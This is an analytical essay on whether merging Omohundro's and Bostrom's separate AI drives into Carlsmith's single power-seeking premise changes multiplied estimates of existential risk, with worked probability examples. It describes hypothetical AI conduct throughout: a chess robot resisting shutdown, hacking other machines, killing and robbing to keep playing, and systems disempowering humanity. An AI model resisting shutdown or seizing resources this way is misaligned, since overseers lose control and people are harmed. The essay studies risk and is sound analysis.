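# Whether Replacing Separate AI Drives with One Power-Seeking Premise Raises Estimated Risk

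## Lists of drives, the single power premise, and the arithmetic of multi-step estimates

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful. For example, a machine that plays chess and a machine that designs medicines each do better if they keep running and have more computing power. The thesis lets people predict part of an advanced AI system's behaviour without knowing its final goal, and some of that behaviour, such as resistance to shutdown, would be dangerous. Many arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) depend on this thesis.

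Writers around 2008 presented the thesis as a list of subgoals and argued for each. A drive premise is a claim that advanced AI systems will tend to have one particular subgoal, such as avoiding shutdown. Later writers often replaced the list with a single claim, the power premise, which says that some advanced AI systems will seek power. Merging means replacing several premises with one, and splitting is the reverse.

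The choice between the two forms is more than a matter of style because some people attach probabilities to the premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gave each of six premises a probability and multiplied them, and other people estimate the risk in the same way. Merging premises leaves fewer probabilities to multiply. If the estimated risk of catastrophe then rises, the longer list may have made it too low, or the shorter version may obscure doubts that the list made explicit.

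### The lists

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote the best-known early list of drives in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". By this account, systems that pursue goals will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will then tend to clarify their goals and write them down as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by desirability. They will try to act as rational economic agents, and to protect both the utility function and the instruments that measure success. Finally, they will protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

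In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from the 2008 conference, Omohundro (2009) worked through the list of drives with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own scoring almost any action that prevents this is worth taking. More computing power would make it better at chess, so it has a reason to break into other machines. Survival and theft aren't part of its goal, but a robot with enough skill at planning would pursue both in order to play chess.

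The number of drives depends on how one groups them. Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving systems counts four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) groups self-modelling, explicit utility functions and increasing rationality under self-improvement, though the 2008 abstract lists them separately. Anyone who treated each drive as a premise and multiplied the probabilities would have four factors or at least eight, depending on the text.

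The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its present name and a tighter form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that a person resists with willpower. He gave the example of filling out a tax return, which is useful for many human goals but which nobody has a drive to do. The paper discusses five subgoals and the conditions under which the reason for pursuing each one weakens or disappears.

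| Subgoal | Why it helps with most final goals | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | Software that can copy itself may place little value on any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present goals will go on working for them | An agent may change its goals to win the trust of partners, or to save storage |
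| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more of what the agent values from the same inputs | The cost of obtaining and learning a new tool may exceed its benefit |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and time serve almost any goal | Rivals may already hold the resources within reach |

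The exceptions in the right-hand column differ from row to row, which matters for estimates. Someone could reasonably think that resource acquisition is very likely but goal-content integrity is doubtful, and would then want to give them separate probabilities.

Omohundro and Bostrom were also not entirely clear about which claim is probable. A drive in Omohundro's sense can exist even if engineers suppress it, so "the system has the drive" is a weaker claim than "the system acts on it". *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two readings of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI of generic design *could* end up with these drives and that it very likely *would*. Someone who assigns 90% to one of these claims and someone who assigns 30% to another may not disagree.

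### One claim in place of several

Carlsmith's report merges the separate drives into one premise about power. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition, so an agent that plans in pursuit of a goal and understands what power would do for it has an incentive to gain and keep power. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, because the more options it has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it prefers. He then treats each of Bostrom's five subgoals as a way of promoting an agent's power to achieve its objectives.

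One of Carlsmith's examples shows why merging separate drives into one premise is attractive. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in an arena with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take the blocks and ramps and lock them in place, in some cases just to keep the other team from using them. An observer could describe this as resource acquisition, a simple form of self-protection, or an attempt to reduce the opponent's options. "Seeking power" covers all three, so the observer doesn't have to choose. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear how much planning these agents did.

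Merging the listed drives into a single power premise partly changes the claim. An agent that guards its goals against alteration ensures that its later self will use whatever options it has for the same end, but it does not obviously gain options. The merged claim also omits the tendency Omohundro describes for AI systems to write their goals down as a utility function. Carlsmith's power premise, in turn, requires that the systems seek power in ways their designers did not intend and on a scale that causes very large damage, and neither list contains these conditions.

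The single power premise is still in use. In his critique *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says concern usually rests on the idea that power itself is an instrumentally convergent goal, and he treats Carlsmith's premises as a leading statement of the argument.

### Multiplying the steps

A conjunctive argument reaches its conclusion only if all its premises hold. To estimate the probability that they all hold, one needs conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. The chain rule then says:

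P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 equally likely futures with advanced AI. In 600 of them, the leading systems avoid shutdown. In 480 of those 600, they also acquire resources, and in 432 of those 480, they also protect their goals from change. The three factors are 60%, 80% and 90%, and their product is 43.2%, the share of futures in which all three drives appear.

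The word "given" matters because multiplying unconditional probabilities can produce the wrong answer. Suppose that systems also acquire resources in 120 of the 400 futures where they do not avoid shutdown. Resource acquisition then occurs in 600 futures overall, or 60%. If goal protection also comes to 60% overall, multiplying the three overall figures would give 21.6%, half the right answer. Carlsmith writes every premise after the first as conditional on the earlier ones. Thorstad restates them without the conditions, which is reasonable for disputing a premise on its own, but in general one cannot multiply the probabilities of premises stated that way.

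The same event can also be divided by adding an earlier step, that the systems can make long-term plans. Suppose this holds in 900 futures, including every future in which the systems avoid shutdown. The first factor is then 90%, and the probability of avoiding shutdown, given that the systems can plan, rises from 60% to 600 out of 900, or about 67%. The remaining factors stay at 80% and 90%, so the product is still 43.2%. The extra step doesn't lower the estimate because the increase in the next factor exactly offsets it.

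This holds for any number of steps. By definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. Writing out each factor of the chain rule in this way gives

P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]

Each numerator cancels against the next denominator until only P(A and B and C) remains. The same happens with twenty steps, so a perfectly consistent reasoner gives an event the same probability whether it is presented as a single claim or split into twenty parts, in any order.

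Researchers who test AI forecasters use the same principle, which lets them detect failures before the outcome is known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a check that requires a forecaster to give the same answer to two wordings of one question, such as whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) states that check as a formula and adds another, which requires that if P implies Q, the forecast for P must not exceed the forecast for Q.

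An old argument holds people to the same standard. If someone's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom mentions this argument in discussing cognitive enhancement, and adds that an agent who expects no such bookmaker has little reason to remove every inconsistency. People who estimate AI risk are mostly in that position, so we can use the consistency result to judge their estimates but should not assume that they satisfy it.

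### How merging can change the answer

If the same person estimates the risk twice from the same evidence, once with separate drive premises and once with the power premise, the two estimates can differ for only three reasons.

The power premise may differ in content from the drive premises taken together. In the invented example, suppose that any one of the three drives counts as power-seeking, and that goal protection never appears without at least one of the others. Power-seeking then occurs in 720 futures, 600 with shutdown avoidance and another 120 with resource acquisition alone. Replacing "all three drives" with "power-seeking" raises the premise's probability from 43.2% to 72%. These figures are consistent, because having all three drives implies having at least one, so the second figure must be at least as high as the first.

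People may also judge the same claim differently when it is split into several premises. They may be reluctant to give any single premise a probability near 100%, so each added premise lowers the product. This reluctance is part of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying poorly judged probabilities. Merging premises can instead bias estimates upward. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into very few premises risks hiding how many things have to be true at once.

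Lastly, the product may leave out some routes to the outcome. Suppose catastrophe follows in 108 of the 432 futures with all three drives, in 10 of the 288 with only one or two, and in 2 of the 280 with none. The estimate from the split argument is 43.2% times 25%, or 10.8%, but catastrophe happens in 120 of the 1,000 futures, so its full probability is 12%. The product correctly gives the probability of catastrophe *by way of all three drives*, and is wrong only if someone reads it as the whole risk. Carlsmith likewise notes that the conclusion could be true even if some of the six premises are false, so their product is a lower bound.

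The consistency result implies that these are the only possibilities. If the merged and split versions describe the same event, cover the same routes to catastrophe, and come from one person whose judgments obey the chain rule, then the two figures are equal.

### A higher estimate and a more accurate one

Does merging raise the estimated probability of catastrophe? When it does, is the new figure closer to the probability that the evidence supports?

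In the invented futures, the estimate under the 72% power premise depends on whether the next factor is adjusted to fit it. A careful estimator lowers that factor because the premise now includes many milder cases. Catastrophe follows in 118 of the 720 power-seeking futures, about 16%, so the product is 11.8%, which is higher than the split version's 10.8% and closer to the full 12%. A careless estimator accepts the wider premise but keeps the old 25% chance of catastrophe, which was right only for systems with all three drives. The product is then 18%, which is also higher than 10.8% but five times as far from 12%.

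A person's merged and split estimates of AI catastrophe should agree when the premises have the same content and cover the same routes. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement alone does not show which. If they agree, both can still be badly wrong, and there is no table of 1,000 futures to check real estimates against. To decide whether a rise in the estimate is a correction, one has to find out where it came from, starting with whether the original argument needed every drive on the list.

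## Whether the argument needs all the drives or only one

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* sorts Omohundro's drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Suppose someone gives each of these a 70% chance of appearing in advanced AI systems and treats them as statistically independent. The probability of the power premise then depends on whether the argument needs all four drives or only one.

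If catastrophe requires all four drives, the relevant probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If any one drive is enough, the relevant probability is over 99%, because the probability that all four are missing is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.81%.

Suppose the same person replaces the four drives with a single power premise and gives it 70%, because each drive had that probability. If the old argument needed all four drives, the premise's probability is nearly triple their combined probability. If it needed only one, the probability has fallen by almost a third. So merging can move an estimate either way, and anyone who objects that it inflates the risk is assuming that the original argument needed every drive.

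### When the drives are not independent

The drives probably aren't independent, since whatever leads a system to protect itself may also lead it to gather resources. If nobody knows how strongly the drives depend on one another, the four 70% figures give only a range for their combined probability.

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, with each of the four drives present in 700 and missing from 300. At one extreme, all four drives appear in the same 700 futures, so the probability of having all four is 70%, and so is the probability of having at least one. At the other extreme, the drives are missing from different futures. Four drives missing from 300 futures each makes 1,200 absences, which is enough for every future to lack at least one drive, so all four could never occur together. If the 300 futures without self-protection are all different from the 300 without resource acquisition,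 every future also has at least one drive.

The probability that an AI has all four drives can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 70%, and the probability that it has at least one can be anywhere from 70% to 100%. An argument might also need some number in between, such as any two of the four.

| Drives the argument needs | Probability if independent | Range if dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
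| At least one | 99.2% | 70% to 100% |
| At least two | 91.6% | 60% to 100% |
| At least three | 65.2% | 40% to 93.3% |
| All four | 24.0% | 0% to 70% |

If each of the four drives has a probability of 70%, the probability that a system has all four is at most 70%, and the probability that it has at least one is at least 70%. Either probability equals 70% only if the drives always appear together. Someone who also gives 70% to the power premise, and means by it either "all four" or "at least one", is therefore committed to the view that advanced systems will have every drive or none. That view is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's account, in which the reason for each subgoal weakens under different conditions. If the argument needs at least three drives, 70% is close to the probability calculated by treating the drives as independent, so merging them into one premise changes the estimate little.

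### What Omohundro and Bostrom intended

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this distinction to models of catastrophe. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires all of several conditions, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable one. Both models are simplifications, according to the entry, because a real disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

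Omohundro's drives look more like alternatives than joint requirements. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave each drive its own argument from the goal of playing good chess. The five sentences cover staying switched on, gaining resources, resisting changes to the goal, making copies and improving algorithms. None uses another as a premise, so a reader who rejects the argument about making copies can still accept the one about staying switched on.

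*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* also attributes separate harms to separate drives. Self-protection alone leads the chess robot to kill, because it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it and nothing in its goal counts against murder. Its need for money separately leads it to rob banks. Omohundro's later warning about the "net effect of all these drives" concerns the total harm they do, and does not imply that serious harm requires all of them, since he has already described such harm from one drive at a time.

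The drives in the 2008 version depend more on one another, because Omohundro based the drive to protect goals on the earlier step of writing them down as a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5* treats the move to a utility function as a key assumption and gives reasons to doubt it. An agent that did not start out with a utility function might judge the change too dangerous, since it could permanently lose values it had failed to write down. It might also get by without the change, as humans do, if others rarely manage to exploit its inconsistencies. These doubts weaken the 2008 argument for goal protection much more than they weaken the 2016 sentences, which require only that the system has a goal and can see what would hinder it.

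Bostrom also argues for each of his five subgoals separately, and his conclusion relies on only some of them. *The Superintelligent Will* concludes that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goal system. Bostrom adds in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Either reason could be enough to make the agent dangerous. Bostrom allows that in some circumstances the agent could best pursue these subgoals by promoting human welfare, but it would destroy people once it expected to do better that way.

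Not every drive on either list is enough for catastrophe by itself. A system that only wants to use its electricity efficiently threatens nobody. Efficiency and self-improvement matter mainly because they make a system more capable, and the same is true of Bostrom's cognitive enhancement and technological perfection. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents without easy ways to acquire and use resources. Both writers are therefore most naturally read as saying that catastrophe requires a motive for harming people, which either self-protection or resource acquisition can supply, and enough capability to act on it.

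With the same invented figures, and with self-improvement standing in for capability, the mixed reading gives

P(self-protection or resource acquisition) × P(self-improvement) = (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) × 0.7 = 0.91 × 0.7, or about 64%.

If the dependence between the drives is unknown, the range is 40% to 70%. The mixed reading therefore gives an estimate well inside the range of 24% to 99%, and a 70% power premise would raise the estimate only slightly. Even this reading may require too much, because developers could build a system that is already capable enough to be dangerous without improving itself.

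Nobody seems to have published an estimate that multiplies separate probabilities for the drives, although one may exist in a little-read post. Omohundro and Bostrom attach no probabilities to individual drives in these works. *AI prediction case study 5* assesses the drives as a single thesis, and Carlsmith does not give them separate factors. The 24% figure is therefore a warning about a calculation someone could make. No known published estimate rose because its author merged a list of drives. People do multiply probabilities for the larger steps of the argument, such as whether anyone will build dangerous systems and whether those systems will escape control, and the choice between "all" and "any" matters there too.

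### Catastrophes that skip a premise

Carlsmith's product covers only those futures in which all six premises are true. His argument is about systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan, and an accurate understanding of what power over people would let them do. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In a footnote, he gives three examples of how power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe although one of the premises is false:

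- People might build dangerous APS systems out of scientific curiosity. This skips the second premise, which says that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems.
- Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, although it was not even superficially attractive to deploy. This skips the third premise, which says that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive.
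- Systems that lack one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Every premise is about APS systems, so the argument does not cover this case at all.

The more often catastrophes happen in these other ways, the further the probability of catastrophe exceeds the product. Carlsmith and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares disagreed about this, among other things. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) wrote that his own probability of catastrophe was higher than the product of his figures for Carlsmith's premises, partly because of "leakage to disjuncts" that the premises exclude. He mainly meant accidental deployment, but he also included a general category of strange and surprising ways some condition might fail. He did not estimate the probability of either.

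Carlsmith replied that he did not put much weight on these routes. He argued that almost any story in which AI causes an existential catastrophe already involves enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. In his view, the main stories also involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He could imagine exceptions, such as cases where alignment is easy and people still fail, but he did not think they accounted for anywhere near half of the probability.

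The wording of the premises supports Carlsmith. Six premises can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the product covers only one of them, but many of the other 63 are impossible or involve no catastrophe. Under the fifth premise, the power-seeking described in the fourth grows until it disempowers humanity, so the fifth can't be true unless the fourth is. The fourth is about deployed APS systems, so it requires the first, that someone is able to build them. If APS systems disempower humanity by seeking power, then, only the second and third of the premises before the fifth can be false.

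If the omitted routes account for a share *s* of the total risk, the total is the product of the premises' probabilities divided by (1 − *s*). Carlsmith's product was about 5%, so the total would be 5.6% if the omitted routes made up a tenth of it, and 10% if they made up half. The omitted routes can't explain most of his disagreement with Soares, because Soares reached 77% by multiplying his own probabilities for a three-premise version of the argument, before adding any other routes.

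Catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking may matter more to someone estimating the risk of AI catastrophe of every kind. Carlsmith limits his estimate to catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive takeover with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. An accumulative catastrophe could presumably happen without any AI system seeking power. The old list of drives and the new power premise both leave out this possibility, so merging the drives doesn't add it to the estimate.

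### Many projects, each with its own chance of catastrophe

The same risk can be conjunctive on a small scale but disjunctive on a large one. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a post on LessWrong, starts with the first project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. This system would directly cause catastrophe only if it pursued goals in a way that gave it an incentive to take over, its developers failed to align it, it got access to resources in the outside world, and it was powerful enough to succeed. The post gives these conditions probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones, for a product of 5.25%. A more pessimistic set of figures (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%) gives about 45%. Instrumental convergence is only part of the first condition, so the individual drives don't have their own factors here either.

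But there will probably be many such projects, and any one of them could end in catastrophe. The author puts their combined risk at about 25%, nearly five times the risk from the first. If every project carried an independent 5.25% risk, six would give about 28% and twenty about 66%. The author expects a very large number of AGIs, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and developers to get better at alignment with practice, which keeps the total below the twenty-project figure. Without those two adjustments, the estimate would approach 100% as the number of projects grew.

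### How a list of alternatives inflates an estimate

A long list of alternative causes can make an event look too likely, which is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone lists ten independent ways AI might cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the right figure for each was 3%, the total should have been about 26%, so overestimating each item by seven percentage points raised the total by almost forty.

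In the extreme case Soares describes, someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain gives each alternative about 50%, and so puts the probability that at least one is true at about 7/8 with three alternatives and 63/64 with six. He was criticizing an appendix to Carlsmith's report that restates the argument in positive terms. In that version, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the premises fails. Soares said it was no comfort that a conjunctive 5% chance of catastrophe had become a disjunctive 95% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that he had meant the positive version to address a different problem, people's tendency to think it virtuous to give any claim a low probability.

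Adding the probabilities of alternatives that overlap causes a further error. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans, and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. If each scenario had a 30% probability, adding them would give an impossible 120%. The probability of at least one occurring would be 76% if they were independent, and 30% if they always occurred together.

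Alternatives also tend to support only one step of a longer argument. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, says that the case for AI quickly outperforming humans in science and engineering "has a disjunctive character", meaning that any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. That is a good reason to give the claim a high probability. But an AI that outperforms humans leads to catastrophe only if other things are also true, and having many ways to reach this step doesn't make those other things more likely.

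*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a later chapter by Sotala, covers several sets of alternatives, including how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain autonomy and when it might turn against humanity. A takeover presumably needs something from each of these categories. If each of the three contains three alternatives, and all nine are independent with a probability of 30%, each category has a 66% chance of being satisfied. The chance that all three are satisfied is only 28%, which is lower than the probability of any single alternative.

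Showing that each item on the list is enough by itself is the hardest part. Soares gives an example of an argument that makes survival depend on several conditions, with figures that he says are not his own. In this example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. This is also a disjunctive argument for catastrophe, because the failure of any one condition is fatal. It therefore implies that humanity would be lost with only 15 years to prepare, even if alignment were fairly easy and the researchers were good at it.

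Carlsmith objected that the result depends mostly on whether survival really needs all three conditions, and said that the probability of this "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". For example, suppose that humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and survives in 40% of the cases where at least one fails. The chance of survival is then 22.5% plus 40% of the remaining 77.5%, or 53.5%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 46.5%, even though the probability of each condition stays the same.

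*AI doom is not only disjunctive* raises a related problem with another of Soares's arguments, which infers that catastrophe is likely from a list of things that must go right. The author says that some of them are over 95% likely once the others have gone well, and that one has more or less happened already, since some people who see themselves as working on alignment do work closely with AI developers. Adding items like these to the list hardly reduces the chance of survival. If ten requirements are each 99% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is still about 90%.

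Soares's remedy is to write a conjunctive argument for survival as well as one for catastrophe, then try to reconcile them. Someone who finds both Carlsmith's argument and the three-condition survival argument plausible gets a 5% risk of catastrophe from the first and at least 77.5% from the second. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap is too wide to ignore. To close it, this person must find catastrophes that Carlsmith's premises leave out, find ways to survive without all three conditions, or change the probabilities of the individual steps.

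## How reluctance to give high probabilities lowers long products

Even when an argument needs every one of its premises, multiplying their probabilities can give too low an answer, because people tend to avoid figures near 100%. Each premise then gets a little less than it deserves, and the shortfalls compound. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from March 2016, made this one of the three errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Yudkowsky, multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages usually gives too small a number for these reasons:

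- People multiply unconditional probabilities, or fail to raise the later ones far enough on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded.
- People overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so the event doesn't need everything on the list.
- People favour probabilities toward the middle of the range, so a long enough list can push the product for any event toward zero.

He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

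He earlier called the mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, and splitting an event into stages looks like a good way to avoid it. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the post on the explanatory website Arbital, warns that multi-stage arguments may sound more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy.

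### Six stages for Trump's nomination

Yudkowsky's main example came from Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. He explained, in a passage that appears in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), that this figure came from assuming a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

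By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, gave Trump 74%. Yudkowsky suggested that this meant something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Arbital has the two figures the other way round, but the product is the same. Without a market price, such figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who had read that events called 90% likely tend to happen less than 90% of the time.

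The Trump case is weak evidence that people avoid high probabilities. Silver assumed 50% for every stage, so that number doesn't show how he would have judged each one separately. Yudkowsky mainly blamed Silver's failure to imagine how much four successes would change his view of Trump. The markets also knew how Trump had passed the four stages, including his margins and which rivals were left, while Silver's 25% had to cover every way he might have passed them. A single nomination also can't refute a 2% forecast, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial probability "might not have been crazy".

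MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's later view that a forecast of 2% or 5% was a mistake but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six equal stages would give that range if each had a probability of 68% to 73%. Raising each stage's probability by about 20 percentage points would therefore have multiplied the estimate by six to ten.

Other people explained the error without mentioning stages. Morris (2016) reported that Silver's team had compared Trump with weak earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver that he had not built a real statistical model and argued that the polls had long pointed to Trump. Wang also distrusted the revised figure and doubted that Silver would have published one if Trump had lost.

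### How small shortfalls compound

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares wrote that someone who splits an event into *n* steps and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps, about 1.6% for six and about 0.1% for ten. If every step gets exactly 50%, the estimate depends only on the number of steps and the evidence has no effect.

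A much milder reluctance can lower a longer product by a similar amount. Suppose that the correct probability of a claim is 90%, and that someone splits it into 24 steps, each conditional on the ones before. If they give every step 95%, which sounds confident, the product is 29%. For the product to be 90%, the steps would need to average about 99.6%. Few people would give 99.6% to any statement about the future of a new technology, and it is hard to say what evidence would justify that figure but not 95%.

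The multiplication is valid by the chain rule, so several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy". One asked whether the fallacy was analysing an event in stages at all, or only making the particular mistakes he described. Yudkowsky's advice went beyond those mistakes. He said that he had never reasoned in this way and didn't recommend it, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". But his three errors are reasons to distrust the individual probabilities, or the belief that the list is complete. They don't count against a product whose factors are accurate and whose steps are all necessary.

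Soares said that as more of the earlier steps are assumed to have succeeded, accurate probabilities for the later steps should become so extreme that further splitting can't lower the total. For an event with a total probability of 74%, six equal steps need 95% each, twelve need 97.5%, and twenty-four need 98.7%. Someone who gives every step 95% gets totals of 74%, 54% and 29%.

The commenters also disagreed about whether the problem is underconfidence or overconfidence. One saw little evidence that the mistake was common and worried more about overconfidence from oversimplified models. Another pointed out that the method leads to overconfidence because it assigns extremely low probabilities to events. The same estimate can be underconfident about each step and overconfident about the result. A person who is too cautious to give more than 50% to any of six steps ends up, after multiplying,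 more than 98% sure that the event won't happen.

### A model of judgments pulled toward 50%

A simple model shows when merging premises corrects this bias and when it creates a new error. Suppose that a person moves every probability one fifth of the way from its true value toward 50%, where the true value is the one that the evidence supports. Then

judged probability = 0.8 × true probability + 10%

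In this example, a person's estimates fall one fifth of the way from the true probability toward 50%, so a true 95% becomes 86%, a true 30% becomes 34%, and a true 50% stays the same. The one-fifth figure is invented, and real people are surely less regular. The person can judge six steps separately and multiply the six estimates, merge the steps in pairs and multiply three estimates, or merge all six steps and make one estimate.

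| True probability of each of six steps | True product | Estimate from six steps | Estimate from three merged steps | Estimate from one merged step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 40% | 56% | 69% |
| 70% | 11.8% | 8.3% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

When every step is 95% likely, merging all six into one makes the estimate much more accurate, leaving it 5 percentage points too low instead of 34. When every step is 30% likely, the six-step estimate is about twice the true value, but the merged estimate is nearly 140 times the true value. This is because the person in this model never gives a claim less than 10%, and so can reach a very small estimate only by multiplying several factors. When every step is 70% likely, merging the steps into three pairs gives an almost exact estimate, because each pair has a true probability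 of 49% and the pull toward 50% hardly changes it.

In every row, the estimate rises as the number of steps falls. This is true in general for arguments that need all their steps. If two steps have true probabilities *p* and *q*, merging them gives 0.8*pq* + 0.1, and judging them separately gives (0.8*p* + 0.1)(0.8*q* + 0.1). The first minus the second is

0.16*pq* − 0.08(*p* + *q*) + 0.09

This expression is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so it is lowest where *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1. At those values, it equals 0.09 when *p* and *q* are the same and 0.01 when they differ. Merging two steps therefore always raises this person's estimate of the pair by at least one percentage point. Merging also raises the estimate for longer lists, because their steps can be merged two at a time. A stronger or weaker pull, or a pull toward some figure other than 50%, would change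 the size of the increase but not its direction.

A rise after merging is thus no evidence that the new estimate is better. If the true product is above 50%, merging must help, because even a single merged judgment is too low. Below 50%, the merged judgment is too high, so merging helps only if this error is smaller than the split estimate's error. For six equal steps, one merged premise comes closer to the truth when the true product is above about 18%, and six separate premises come closer when it is below that.

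These results depend on people overestimating improbable things as well as underestimating probable ones. Someone who judges accurately but refuses to go above 90% would estimate 53% for six steps that are each 95% likely, while merging the steps would give the correct 74%. Six steps of 30% would give 0.07% whether or not they were merged. Merging never pushes this person's estimate above the true value. Yudkowsky's "middle-tending" describes a pull from both ends, but experiments are needed to show which pattern real people follow.

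The four drives from the earlier example are independent, and each has a true probability of 70%. If the argument needs all four, the true figure is 24%. When judgments are pulled one fifth of the way toward 50%, four separate premises give 19%, and a single premise that means "all four" gives 29%. Merging raises the estimate by half, but both figures are about five points from the truth, so this example is close to the point where merging stops improving accuracy. If any one drive is enough, merging lowers the estimate instead. The true figure is then 99.2%, separate judgments give 98.7%, and a single premise that means "at least one" gives 89%.

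### Kaufman's defence of splitting

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman listed the things that could go wrong, gave each a probability, and concluded that revival was unlikely. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" and said that Kaufman made the first two errors at length and invited the reader to make the third. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agreed that people can mislead themselves by misusing the method, but denied that he had done so and defended the method as a good way to make predictions.

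Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities from the start and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine a series of successes as vividly as if one had seen them, and called this a real reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he had tried to allow for this, for instance by giving a low probability to simulations being too expensive to run, since a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

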